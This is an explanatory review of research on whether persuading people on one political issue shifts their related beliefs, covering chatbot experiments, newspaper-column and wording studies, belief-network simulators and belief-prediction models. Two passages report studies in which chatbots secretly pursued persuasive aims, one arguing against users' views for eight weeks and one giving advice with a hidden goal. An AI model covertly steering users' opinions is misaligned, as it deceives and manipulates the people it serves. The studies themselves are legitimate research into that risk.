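Feelings toward political opponents may depend more on who is speaking. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports an experiment in which people felt less animosity toward the opposing side when they believed its message came from an AI rather than a person. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations between 1,983 US adults and a chatbot whose apparent party and policy position varied independently. Polarisation fell when the chatbot's position was not the one people expected from its party, as when a chatbot presented as a Republican took a position associated with Democrats. This effect may depend on what people believe their opponents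 think, which an argument about the policy itself does not address.

### From candidates to parties and voters

The supplement to the voting study by Lin and colleagues also reports how participants felt about parties and voters. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, participants talked with an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates. They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. They also rated how they felt about the two parties or, in Poland, about each candidate's voters. The table compares participants whose AI argued for one candidate with those whose AI argued for the other, and shows how far their ratings differed after the conversation. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard chatbot, not the versions that had to avoid facts or personalised arguments.

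| Country | Candidate preference | Feelings toward each side |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3 points | Democrats 0.0, Republicans 0.3 |
| Canada | about 10 points | Liberals 2.2, Conservatives 3.9 |
| Poland | about 10 points | Trzaskowski voters 5.1, Nawrocki voters 4.5 |

All four effects in Canada and Poland were statistically significant, and neither American effect was. This doesn't show that the link between candidate and party is weaker in the United States, because the focal effect there was also much smaller, leaving less change to spread. A spillover ratio of 0.3 is consistent with all six results. At that ratio, feelings toward each American party would have changed by only about 0.9 points, which is within the confidence intervals.

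The Polish result is the most surprising, because it concerns feelings about ordinary people, which hardly changed in Walter's study. The type of argument may explain the difference. If a chatbot persuades someone that Karol Nawrocki would be a good president, that person also has a reason to think better of the people who vote for him. Walter's chatbot argued for a compromise, which doesn't make people at either extreme look more reasonable. The Canadian results may partly reflect direct persuasion, since a case for Mark Carney will usually include some praise for the Liberal Party's policies.

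### Opinions on other issues

None of these experiments shows whether someone persuaded to support more immigration also changes their mind about taxes or policing. Very few chatbot experiments have measured opinions on issues other than the one discussed, even though some of the experiments are very large.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, studied 76,977 people and 707 political issues, but the effects they report are on the issue that each person discussed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had chatbots argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and measured attitudes to the policy in question. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants gave their view of the topic again after the conversation,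 along with their trust in AI and their opinion of the conversation. (Survey experiments without chatbots have measured other issues more often, and usually find little change in them.)

One large study, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), did ask everyone about several policies. It randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six AI models and one of 12 topics, which contained 65 policy proposals in all. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the AI, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest talked about travel. The AI tended to change opinions in the same direction as *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts.

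Each participant rated only the proposals within their own topic, so the study can't show whether a conversation about energy changed views on tax. But it might show smaller spillovers between proposals on the same topic. The alternative energy topic has eight proposals, including more solar power, new nuclear plants and investment in hydrogen. Someone who talks only about nuclear power still rates the hydrogen proposal afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues don't separate the proposals that came up in a conversation from those that didn't, but they have made their data and code public.

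Separating them would not be enough to measure spillover reliably, because participants chose what to talk about. A participant who asks about nuclear power may already be rethinking their views on energy, and those views might have changed even if the conversation had been about travel. Researchers would have to randomise which proposal the AI brings up and keep the AI from mentioning the others.

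DeliberationBench provides weak evidence that conversations don't push people toward their party's whole set of positions. If they did, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans should have widened, but it grew by only 0.03 points on an 11-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. In the deliberative polls, the gap had shrunk by 0.31 points.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, participants had a conversation because researchers asked them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive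 conversation.

The secret persuasion changed attitudes to the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world.

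Both of Kalla's figures are for attitudes to the policy itself, but they give an idea of how small the spillover would be. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, the effect on other theories, measured in standard deviations, was 0.18 times the effect on the theory discussed. At that ratio, eight weeks of secret persuasion would change a related attitude by about 0.006 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting that change in a simple comparison of two groups would require roughly 400,000 people in each. The open conversation would produce a spillover of about 0.065 standard deviations, and detecting it would require about 3,700 people per group, more than Kalla's whole sample. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce both sample sizes, but the secret persuasion test would probably still need more than 100,000 people per group.

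For a dependent attitude the ratio could be higher, perhaps 0.5, which would still make the spillover only 0.017 standard deviations. But a small average can include larger effects on a few people. If only one user in ten discussed the policy, and those users changed by 0.34 standard deviations while the rest did not change, the average would be 0.034. Spillover among the users who discussed it could be as large as in a survey experiment.

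The estimate also applies only to a chatbot that argues about a single policy. A chatbot with a consistent slant could mention untrustworthy officials while discussing taxes, vaccines and elections. Each remark might have very little effect on views about that topic, but all of them would be relevant to whether people trust officials. In the worked example, arguing that officials rarely manage a cover-up changed the untargeted belief more than the targeted one. The small effect Kalla found on one policy therefore doesn't rule out a larger cumulative effect on beliefs that come up in many conversations.

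## Survey experiments on linked political opinions

Political scientists and psychologists who study written messages have measured untargeted opinions more often than chatbot researchers have. A newspaper column or graph usually persuades less than a good chatbot, but every participant sees the same one, so researchers know exactly which issues it mentions.

### Four newspaper columns

Coppock and Green used four libertarian opinion columns from national publications. The first argued that politicians spend transport money on new projects while old rail lines decay. The second, by Senator Rand Paul, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. The third proposed giving soldiers extra pay to buy private insurance in place of government veterans' benefits, and the fourth defended Wall Street traders. Participants read one column or none, then answered four questions on each of the four issues. Those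 who read a column therefore answered 4 questions on its issue and 12 on issues it did not discuss.

The experiment ran three times: with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks; with Lucid, an online survey panel; and with a sample of elites, made up of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Of the elites, 71% had a graduate degree and 97% read the news every day.

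| | Mechanical Turk | Lucid | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,001 | 2,524 | 2,181 |
| Average correlation between opinions on different issues | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Effect on the column's own issue, in standard deviations | 0.42 | 0.245 | 0.22 |
| Effect on the other issues, in standard deviations | 0.004 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The columns significantly changed 39 of 48 answers about their own issues. They changed 9 of 144 answers about other issues, when chance alone would produce about 7, and none of the 9 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Across the three samples, the spillover ratio was −0.014, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.06. (The article twice printed this ratio without its minus sign. *Errata*, a note on the article, corrects both places and seven other misstatements, none of which changes a conclusion.)

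Coppock and Green found no spillover later either. They questioned the elites again after 10 days and the Mechanical Turk workers after 10 and 30 days. Readers' opinions on the issue their column discussed still differed from the control group's, but their opinions on the other issues still did not.

Coppock and Green conclude that changing one opinion need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions go together. The general claim is well supported, but the public samples provide little evidence about people whose opinions go together, because opinions on different issues were barely correlated in those samples. If the links between opinions within each person were as strong as the correlations across people, the ratio on Mechanical Turk would be about 0.06, which the study could not have distinguished from zero.

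The elite data provide the more informative test. By the same reasoning, the elites' correlation of 0.22 suggests a spillover ratio of about 0.22. The measured ratio was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.26, which just includes 0.22. However, random noise in people's answers lowers correlations but not spillover ratios. Without it, the elites' correlation would be higher than 0.22 and probably above the interval. The elite data therefore suggest that static constraint was stronger than dynamic constraint, but less firmly than the near-zero effects in the table imply.

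Coppock and Green expected any spillover to occur through a shared theme, that government wastes money and interferes with markets. Readers who lost confidence in the government's ability to run railways might also lose confidence in its ability to care for veterans. In two nearly identical questions, participants estimated how many cents of each dollar the government wastes on transport and how many it wastes on veterans' benefits. But much of the columns' argument is specific to one issue, such as the maintenance backlog of Boston's transit system, and the Wall Street column is mostly about traders. Such arguments can change the focal belief alone, like the worked example's proof that a video is fake.

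### Issues with closer links

Coppock and Green next tried issues with a more obvious connection. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of the participants, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", and this group agreed 0.44 points more on a seven-point scale. Everyone then answered four more questions about religion and public life, such as whether officials with religious objections should have to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. Answers to all five questions correlated with each other at between 0.3 and 0.7, but the extra words did not make people more favourable to religious claims in general. In a replication with nearly 3,000 people, the only significant difference was opposite to the expected direction, as the group that had read about religious employers was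 4 percentage points less likely to excuse the officials.

This test is weaker than it looks because the extra words may not have changed anyone's opinion. Someone who thinks religious employers should have an exemption but other employers should not will answer the two versions differently while holding the same beliefs. If no belief changed, the experiment can't show whether changing one belief also changes related ones.

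A second wording experiment, which Coppock and Green describe in their *Supplementary Materials* (2020), has the same weakness but a less clear result. People supported spending on "welfare" less than spending on "aid to the poor". Those who read "welfare" were then slightly less supportive of the government reducing income differences, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale in the original experiment and 0.12 in the replication. Neither difference is significant alone, but their average, weighted by precision, is 0.15 points, with a margin of error of 0.13. Their support for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, hardly differed from the other group's.

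The remaining experiment did change a belief. Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White ran it first, and Coppock and Green repeated it. Participants saw a graph of income inequality in the United States. In one version the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, so the rise looked small, while the other zoomed in, so the same rise looked dramatic. The zoomed graph made people more likely to believe that inequality had increased dramatically, by 26 percentage points in the original and 23 in the replication. It lowered their belief that the economic system is fair by only 0.18 and 0.07 standard deviations, respectively, and neither effect was statistically significant.

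Coppock and Green count this as little evidence of dynamic constraint, but a modest spillover would produce the same result. In the two studies combined, perceived fairness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations. Belief about inequality changed by about half a standard deviation, so the spillover ratio is about 0.2, with a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.4. The 2024 conspiracy experiment found 0.18 in the same units. The inequality experiments can't show that spillover occurred, or that it was smaller than in the conspiracy experiment.

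Coppock and Green also point out that the people a message persuades may be those whose opinions are least connected, while people with tightly linked opinions hold on to all of them. The Causal Attitude Network predicts something similar, since stronger links make each belief harder to change. If so, an experiment would measure spillover mainly in the people least likely to show it. This objection is weaker for the inequality graph because it changed so many people's answers, but at least half of those who saw it presumably answered as they would have anyway.

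### Pressure to be consistent

Coppock and Green suggest that if elites don't adjust one opinion when another changes, their opinions go together because other people make them consistent. For example, a member of Congress who opposes government spending in general but wants more of it on one programme will soon face criticism from party leaders, interest groups and commentators.

They tested whether this kind of pressure works on ordinary people. Participants said whether they preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, then whether they wanted to change spending on education. Between a quarter and a third contradicted themselves, mostly by wanting both a smaller government and more education spending. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to half of these people and asked about education again. All of them then gave their views on five other budgets: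 Social Security, Medicare, health care for low-income families, defence and foreign aid.

The researchers averaged the five answers on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to +1 (increase everything). Among people who preferred a smaller government, the reminder lowered the average by 0.17 in the first sample and 0.15 in the second. Their answers were still inconsistent with that preference after the reminder, because they wanted more increases than cuts, with averages of about 0.14 and 0.08. Too few supporters of larger government had contradicted themselves to give a clear result for that group.

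People can therefore bring several opinions into line when someone points out a conflict, but this finding falls short of explaining elites' opinions. The participants were members of the public who faced this pressure only once, in a survey, minutes before answering. They may also have resolved the conflict by weakening their preference for small government, which the experiment did not measure again.

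People also learn which opinions belong together without anyone scolding them. In an experiment Brandt describes in his interview with Grossmann, participants read that either Democrats or Republicans supported a farm subsidy policy that few participants knew anything about. They tended to adopt their own party's position, and they came to see the policy as connected with the party and with almost every other attitude in the study. A correlation between views on farm subsidies and views on abortion could develop this way even if no one ever reasoned from one to the other.

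### Predicting which attitudes will change

An average across many untargeted opinions can hide changes in a few of them. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) therefore tested whether the change in an attitude depends on how close it is to the targeted one. They ran two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, after three pilot studies with 2,788 more.

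Participants first completed a survey of their political attitudes, which the researchers used to estimate a network for the whole sample. Distance in such a network is usually the length of the shortest path between two attitudes, with strong links counting as short. For example, if attitudes to terrorism are strongly linked to attitudes to immigration, and those are weakly linked to attitudes to welfare, then immigration is close to terrorism and welfare is further away. The researchers used the network to predict which attitudes would change and by how much, and they preregistered these predictions.

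In a second survey, researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two manipulations. One manipulation targeted attitudes to banking in both experiments. The other targeted attitudes to terrorism in the first experiment and to crime in the second. The manipulations changed both the targeted attitudes and other attitudes. The other attitudes typically changed more if they were closer to the target.

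The changes were small. Brandt says in the interview that they are "not big", because each is a secondary result of an already modest persuasive effect. Each would be hard to detect on its own. Suppose a message changes its target attitude by 0.25 standard deviations and a closely related attitude by a fifth as much, or 0.05. With about 1,000 people per group, the margin of error on the related attitude is about 0.09, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier answers. Distance can still be a useful predictor across many attitudes, because a pattern can be clear even when no single change is. But predicting which attitudes will change more is different from predicting a change large enough to matter.

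This result is compatible with the one from the newspaper columns. If a quarter of the untargeted opinions had a spillover ratio of 0.2 and the rest had a ratio of zero, the average would be 0.05, which is within Coppock and Green's confidence interval.

It is harder to tell whether the change spread from the targeted attitude to the others. Attitudes that are close in a network are often about similar things, so a message about terrorism may also contain reasons to change one's mind about immigration. Direct persuasion of this kind would produce the same pattern. Coppock and Green list 17 ways a message could affect both a targeted and an untargeted attitude, and only 8 involve a belief system. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also found that changes in the targeted attitude generally accounted for changes in the others but, as in the Kirk study, random assignment does not fully support this kind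 of analysis.

A network explains the result better than a general outlook does, but a general outlook remains possible. Attitudes with large loadings on an outlook tend to be close to each other, so a change in outlook could also affect the target's neighbours most. The two targets in each experiment offer a way to check. If the messages weakened a general outlook, the same attitudes should move most whichever target the message was about.

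It is slightly surprising that the network predicted anything, because the researchers estimated the network from differences between people. Such differences are apparently at least a rough guide to how one person's attitudes are connected.

*Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a larger test of a similar idea. The researchers used a network from a survey of 6,093 people and invited them to repeat the survey five times over about 10 weeks, with interventions in the third and fifth rounds. Changing a central variable also affected the variables connected to it, but the results suggest that this happens when the intervention affects its target relatively strongly.

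### Are central attitudes harder to change?

*Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) tested the prediction that central attitudes, those with many strong links to others, are harder to change because the linked attitudes support them. The researchers ran three experiments with 890 conservatives and two groups of about 1,300 liberals. They used *moral reframing*, which presents a position in terms of values the audience already holds. For example, a message might tell conservatives that protecting forests keeps the nation's land pure. Nine of the 12 attempts at persuasion worked, and persuasion worked about as well on central attitudes as on peripheral ones, however the researchers measured centrality.

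However, moral reframing may be an unusually effective way to change a central attitude. Links between beliefs should make it harder to change one in a way that conflicts with the others, but reframing makes the new position appear to agree with them. An ordinary argument that ignores the person's values might be less persuasive.

The preprint *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change than peripheral attitudes* reports that in surveys of 2,731 Americans, central attitudes were more stable over time than peripheral ones. When messages argued against central attitudes, participants had more negative thoughts and feelings and rated the arguments as worse, but they changed their minds about as much as when messages argued against peripheral attitudes.

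These findings could be consistent if related attitudes influence each other slowly. An attitude might change just after a message, then drift back over the following weeks under the influence of other beliefs. Central attitudes would then look stable in surveys months apart but easy to change in an experiment that asks again within minutes. In that case, how far a change in a central attitude spreads may depend on whether it affects related attitudes before they reverse it. Researchers could test this by measuring whether persuasion fades faster on central attitudes than on others.

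### Telling people that two issues are connected

Perhaps people fail to adjust related opinions because they don't think of them. Turgut Keskintürk formalises this explanation in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*. Two beliefs, rated from 0 to 1, ought to match. Leaving them inconsistent has a cost that grows with the square of the gap between them, and searching one's memory to bring the second into line also has a cost. A person revises the second belief only if

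λ × gap² > c × k

Here λ is how much the inconsistency bothers the person, k is the effort the search takes, and c is 1 unless something in the environment, such as a cue that links the issues, makes the search easier. If λ = 1 and k = 0.09, a message that opens a gap of 0.2 causes discomfort of 0.04, which is less than the effort of searching, so the person does nothing. A gap of 0.4 causes discomfort of 0.16, and the person revises the second belief. If a cue lowers c to 0.3, the effort falls to 0.027, and a gap of 0.2 is enough for the person to revise the second belief.

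*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, the preprint of the experiment, tested this with 2,414 Americans. Some saw the zoomed graph of income inequality and others saw an animation about social mobility (people's chances of moving up or down the economic ladder). Half of each group also read a cue linking the two issues. After the graph, for instance, they read that some experts suggest inequality may be linked to differences in mobility. There was also a control group.

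Both treatments had large effects on beliefs about their own issue, but neither detectably changed beliefs about the other issue, with or without the cue. With the cue, the estimates were in the expected direction but very imprecise. Each of the five groups had about 480 people. If the focal effect was half a standard deviation and the true spillover ratio was 0.2, a simple comparison of two groups that size would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the spillover.

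The cue was also mild. It did not explain why inequality and mobility might be connected, or state that a person who believes inequality has risen should believe mobility is low. Coppock and Green did change other answers when they reminded participants that two of their own opinions conflicted. When Keskintürk later showed people their answers about inequality and mobility, most said the answers were consistent. In the model, someone who sees no gap has no reason to search, no matter how easy a cue makes searching.

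Keskintürk also reports knowing at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint. They usually found mixed, negative or hard-to-interpret results, and almost all left the work unpublished. This is one person's recollection, and unclear results are not evidence of zero spillover. But if studies that find spillover are more likely to be published, the published ratios will be too high on average. Keskintürk had also decided not to try to publish this experiment, but later posted the results, data and code online.

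### When the speaker connects the issues

Opinions on two issues can also affect each other even when the issues are unrelated. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2026) describes survey experiments with about 6,500 Americans that tested how people respond to an economic argument when the speaker also takes a moral position. In the main experiment, people gave their view on abortion, then read a message for or against joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries mostly around the Pacific. In some versions, the speaker also argued for or against abortion rights. The table compares support for the agreement among people who read those versions with support among people who read only the trade argument.

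| Trade argument | Speaker shares the reader's view on abortion | Speaker opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| For joining | +2 points | −13 points |
| Against joining | −1 point | +20 points |

Disagreement about abortion made both trade arguments less persuasive. On its own, the argument against joining lowered support by about 48 points compared with reading nothing. It lowered support by about 28 points when the speaker disagreed with the reader about abortion. The argument for joining raised support by only about 2 points on its own, and when it came from a disagreeing speaker, support was 11 points lower than if people had read nothing.

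People judged the speaker and treated the trade argument accordingly. Nobody had to change their mind about abortion for this to happen, so it is not spillover in the sense used for the other experiments. Two further tests support this reading. An anti-abortion message on its own did not meaningfully change support for the trade agreement. In a follow-up with speakers described as non-partisan, pro-choice participants reacted against the trade argument when the same speaker also made the anti-abortion statement, but not when an unrelated speaker made it.

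Agreeing with the speaker on abortion increased persuasion less than trust alone would predict. Suppose a reader who doesn't know a speaker's view on abortion thinks there is a 60% chance that they agree. If only trust mattered, her response to the trade argument would be an average of her responses to an ally and to an opponent, weighted by those odds. If learning that the speaker is an opponent reduces the argument's effect by 13 points, learning that the speaker is an ally should increase it by about 13 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 8.7 points. The actual increase was about 2 points, although support for joining was already high and had little room to rise. But agreement also added almost nothing to the argument against joining, which had plenty of room to gain. Bonomi therefore suggests that disagreement makes people see the speaker as a member of an opposing group, and the policy as something that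 group wants.

Bonomi finds the same effect, of about 8 points, when a speaker combines a tax proposal with support for banning adoption by transgender people. Economic disagreement did not detectably change how people received moral arguments, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect runs only one way. The key comparison in the abortion experiment had only 131 people, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 16. The interval in the adoption experiment runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 5, so neither excludes a reverse effect of 8 points.

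These reactions can also create static constraint. When a message persuades only the readers who share the speaker's moral views, opinions on trade and abortion become more closely correlated, as they did after some of Bonomi's messages. A researcher who estimated a network from later surveys might link trade and abortion, even though changing someone's opinion on one would not change their opinion on the other.

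### Why conspiracy theories might be different

The 2024 conspiracy experiment found spillover to other theories, while Coppock and Green detected none from the newspaper columns. The chatbot changed the belief it targeted by 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 or less for the columns, and spillover is easier to detect when the targeted belief changes more. But this would not explain the difference if spillover were always the same fraction of the change in the targeted belief, because the columns' confidence interval excludes the conspiracy experiment's ratio of 0.18.

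The ratio itself would have to grow with the focal effect. Coppock and Green expect larger changes to be more likely to reach the underlying belief system. One reason comes from Keskintürk's model, in which the penalty for inconsistency depends on the square of the gap, so a change three times as large creates nine times as much pressure to revise related beliefs. The COVID-19 interventions also fit this idea, but nobody in these experiments varied the strength of persuasion on one belief while keeping everything else the same.

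A simpler explanation is that conspiracy theories are more closely related to each other than political issues are. The average correlation between two theories in the 2024 study was about 0.375, compared with 0.06 or less between the political issues in Coppock and Green's public samples. Someone who doubts one alleged cover-up has an obvious reason to doubt another, but getting from the upkeep of railways to a flat tax takes several steps of reasoning. The link in the inequality experiment was closer than in the columns, and its estimated ratio of about 0.2 was close to that of the conspiracy study, though far less certain.

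The form of persuasion may also matter. Coppock and Green mention one exception to the usual pattern, an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which canvassers' doorstep conversations with voters about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. Like a chatbot, a canvasser can respond to a person's own reasons and easily say things that bear on more than one issue. But the two issues are closely related, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the conversation or the similarity of the issues was responsible.

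The contrast could arise because belief in conspiracy theories depends more on a person's general outlook than policy opinions do. In another experiment that Coppock and Green review, Peyton changed people's trust in government but not their support for redistribution. Trust in government looks like a belief that many others should depend on, like the belief about cover-ups in the worked example. But people's views on taxing the rich also depend on their interests, values and party, while their belief that officials hid a crime depends much more directly on whether they think officials would do such a thing.

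## Computer models tested against people's belief changes

A spillover ratio averages over people who may connect their beliefs very differently. A computer model of a single person can make a more specific prediction by using her earlier beliefs and what the chatbot told her to estimate how she will rate each belief afterwards. PersuasionTrace, which Moore and colleagues released in June 2026, does this with a small belief network. It simulates a participant, so researchers can compare its ratings with those of people who had similar conversations.

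### A network for each claim

For each of 27 debate propositions, Moore and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write four beliefs that might explain why people accept or reject it, and draw arrows between them. For "Social media are making people stupid," the beliefs were that algorithms favour emotionally charged misinformation, that constant scrolling shortens attention spans, that short attention spans and misinformation impair people's thinking, and that digital literacy programmes reduce the harm. One arrow runs from the belief about scrolling to the belief about impaired thinking, and another runs from that belief to the proposition.

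The network also needs probabilities. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations. A version of Llama 3.1 estimated how likely a randomly selected American adult would be to give each combination as survey answers, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate each belief's probability table. They then removed arrows that the estimates didn't support and beliefs that no longer led to the proposition, which left an average of 3.45 beliefs per network.

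The links therefore come from a language model's guess about static constraint, meaning which beliefs occur together in Americans. PersuasionTrace uses the same links to calculate what happens when a belief changes, so it assumes that dynamic constraint is equally strong.

### One message, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are those of PersuasionTrace. Suppose a simulated participant rates every statement at 50. The persuader, arguing for the proposition, writes that endless short clips wear down people's attention until they can't finish a long article.

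First, GPT-5.4 mini splits the message into separate claims, up to a maximum of five. This message contains one. The model records which belief the claim bears on (attention spans, with a relevance of 0.9) and how strongly it supports the persuader's side (0.9, where 0.5 is neutral). It also scores how much the claim relies on logic, on emotion and on the speaker's authority. Each simulated participant responds to only one of these three. If this one responds to logic, and the claim scores 0.8 for logic, the calculation is:

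strength = (0.8 / 3) × 0.9 = 0.24

direction = 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8

multiplier = 1 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 1.19

The odds that scrolling shortens attention spans rise from 1 to 1.19, which raises the belief from 50% to about 54.4%. To make this change, PersuasionTrace takes every combination of true and false beliefs in which this one is true, multiplies its probability by 1.19, and then rescales all the combinations so that they add up to 1. This is Jeffrey's rule, and it also changes the linked beliefs. If the link from attention spans to impaired thinking is 0.6, and the link from impaired thinking to the proposition is 0.5, belief in impaired thinking rises by 2.6 points and belief in the proposition by 1.3. An argument about the proposition itself would change the beliefs behind it in the same way. A claim about a link, such as that a short attention span doesn't make anyone stupid, changes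 the link itself.

GPT-5.4 mini then receives the new ratings and writes a short reply in character. The persuader answers, and the process repeats for four turns.

### Replaying real conversations

To compare the simulator with people, Moore and colleagues asked 84 participants to rate the proposition about social media and the related beliefs before and after a conversation with GPT-5. GPT-5 argued against the proposition if the participant had rated it above 50, and for it otherwise. The researchers then ran new conversations in which the simulator started with a participant's beliefs, and measured how far its final ratings were from people's. They did the same with two ordinary language models, one of which had a description of the network in its prompt but made no calculations with it. For 76 participants, they could also compare the simulated ratings with those of other people who had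 started with similar beliefs.

The table shows the results of this replay and of three other tests. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Network | Language model with the network in its prompt | Language model alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay error | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Change after bare repetition, minus change after GPT-5's arguments | −6.9 | +9.8 | +7.6 | – |
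| Gap between arguing for and arguing against | 7.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 | – |

Only the replay bears on spillover, and there the network beat the language models by about 0.2 points. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal, not a decisive separation. All three simulators came closer to the participants' ratings than other people's ratings did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because another person's rating includes that person's own quirks and noise, so a guess near the average can easily be closer.

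The replay could hardly have distinguished a network model from one with no spillover. Its error score averages the errors in the final rating of the proposition, the final ratings of the related beliefs, and the amount the related beliefs changed. Of the 84 participants, 44 changed their rating of the proposition by about 4 points and 40 changed theirs by about 44 points, for an average of 23 points in the persuader's direction. Some of that shift is probably regression to the mean, because GPT-5 always argued against the side people had started on.

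The paper reports errors for the related beliefs but not how far those beliefs moved. If they moved 0.28 times as far as the proposition, as in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, the average change was 6.4 points. Suppose also that individual changes had a standard deviation of 18 points. A simulator that predicted 6.4 points for everyone would be wrong by 14.4 points on average, and one that predicted no change would be wrong by 15.3. The replay error averages three errors, two of them for related beliefs, so leaving out spillover would raise it by only about 0.6 points. A sample of 76 people is too small to detect such a difference reliably.

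The data are public, so other researchers could calculate how far the related beliefs moved, but the result wouldn't be a spillover ratio because no control group rated those beliefs after an irrelevant conversation. GPT-5 also probably argued about most of them directly, since they are reasons for or against the proposition. For example, it is hard to argue that social media aren't making people stupid without mentioning attention spans.

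### Where the network did clearly better

The network's larger advantages probably have little to do with links between beliefs. For the human-likeness score, GPT-5.4 saw each conversation and the participant's changing ratings of the proposition, but not the ratings of related beliefs. The network's replies also came from a detailed prompt, with instructions to keep them short, ask questions and push back against unconvincing styles of argument. The plain language model's prompt only had an instruction to reply as the participant. Some of the 17-point difference may therefore come from better writing instructions.

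In the repetition test, the persuader only stated in each turn that the proposition was true, or only that it was false. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain language model's rating moved by 0.3 points when GPT-5 argued with it and by 89 points when the persuader repeated itself. The network's ratings moved less under repetition than under argument, but the update rule almost guarantees this because a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority, so its strength is close to zero. A single-number model with the same rule would also resist repetition, but Moore and colleagues didn't test one, or test how people respond to bare repetition.

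The last test compared arguing for a proposition with arguing against it from a mirrored starting point. A language model with the network in its prompt went from 1 to 93 when the persuader argued that felons should regain the vote, but stayed at 99 when the persuader argued that they shouldn't. The network's own shifts in the two directions were closer in size.

These tests show that the choice of simulator matters. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading AI models and a sixth persuader that only repeated itself. Repetition came first or second when language models simulated the person being persuaded, but last when the network did. A developer who trained a chatbot on the wrong simulator might teach it little more than to repeat itself.

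Predicting how a conversation will change even one belief is difficult. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim. Four language models then separately predicted each person's final rating of one belief from the first rating and the transcript. The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, so the transcripts contained useful information. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change for everyone would have done nearly as well. Adding people's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and current models may do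 better.

### Predicting beliefs that people haven't stated

Other models leave out persuasion and predict one of a person's beliefs from the others. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used about 197,000 votes by 40,000 users of Debate.org. They turned each vote into a sentence, such as "I disagree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and trained a language model to represent each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Training moved two points closer together if users who held one belief tended to hold the other, and further apart if they tended to hold its opposite.

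A person's position in this space is the average of their beliefs. To predict their vote in a new debate, the model picks whichever side is closer. It was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 53% for always choosing the more popular side. The prediction was more reliable when one side was much closer. When the two sides were almost equally far away, people chose the closer one about half the time. When one side was two and a half times as far away as the other, they almost always chose the closer one.

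The main dimension of the space separated Democrats from Republicans and Christians from atheists, and it also divided views on abortion, gay marriage and evolution. This dimension looks like a general outlook, but one outlook can't account for all the patterns, because opinions on PlayStation divided along another dimension and fans of *Harry Potter* and *Twilight* divided along still others.

Who people are may predict their beliefs almost as well as their other beliefs do. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) gave nine small open-weight models different information about 5,775 users of the same website. The score in the table gives equal weight to correctly predicting agreement and disagreement.

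| Information about the user | All topics | Religion | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 63.1 | 48.4 |
| Earlier votes | 56.5 | 62.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 65.7 | 51.8 |

Once the models had a user's demographics, adding an average of 16 earlier votes improved the result by less than 2 points. This fits Converse's view that people mostly learn sets of opinions from the groups they belong to. However, the demographic profiles included labels such as "Libertarian" and "Agnostic", which are close to being beliefs themselves. The label "Agnostic", for example, already reveals much of a person's view about God.

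### Current beliefs and hypothetical changes

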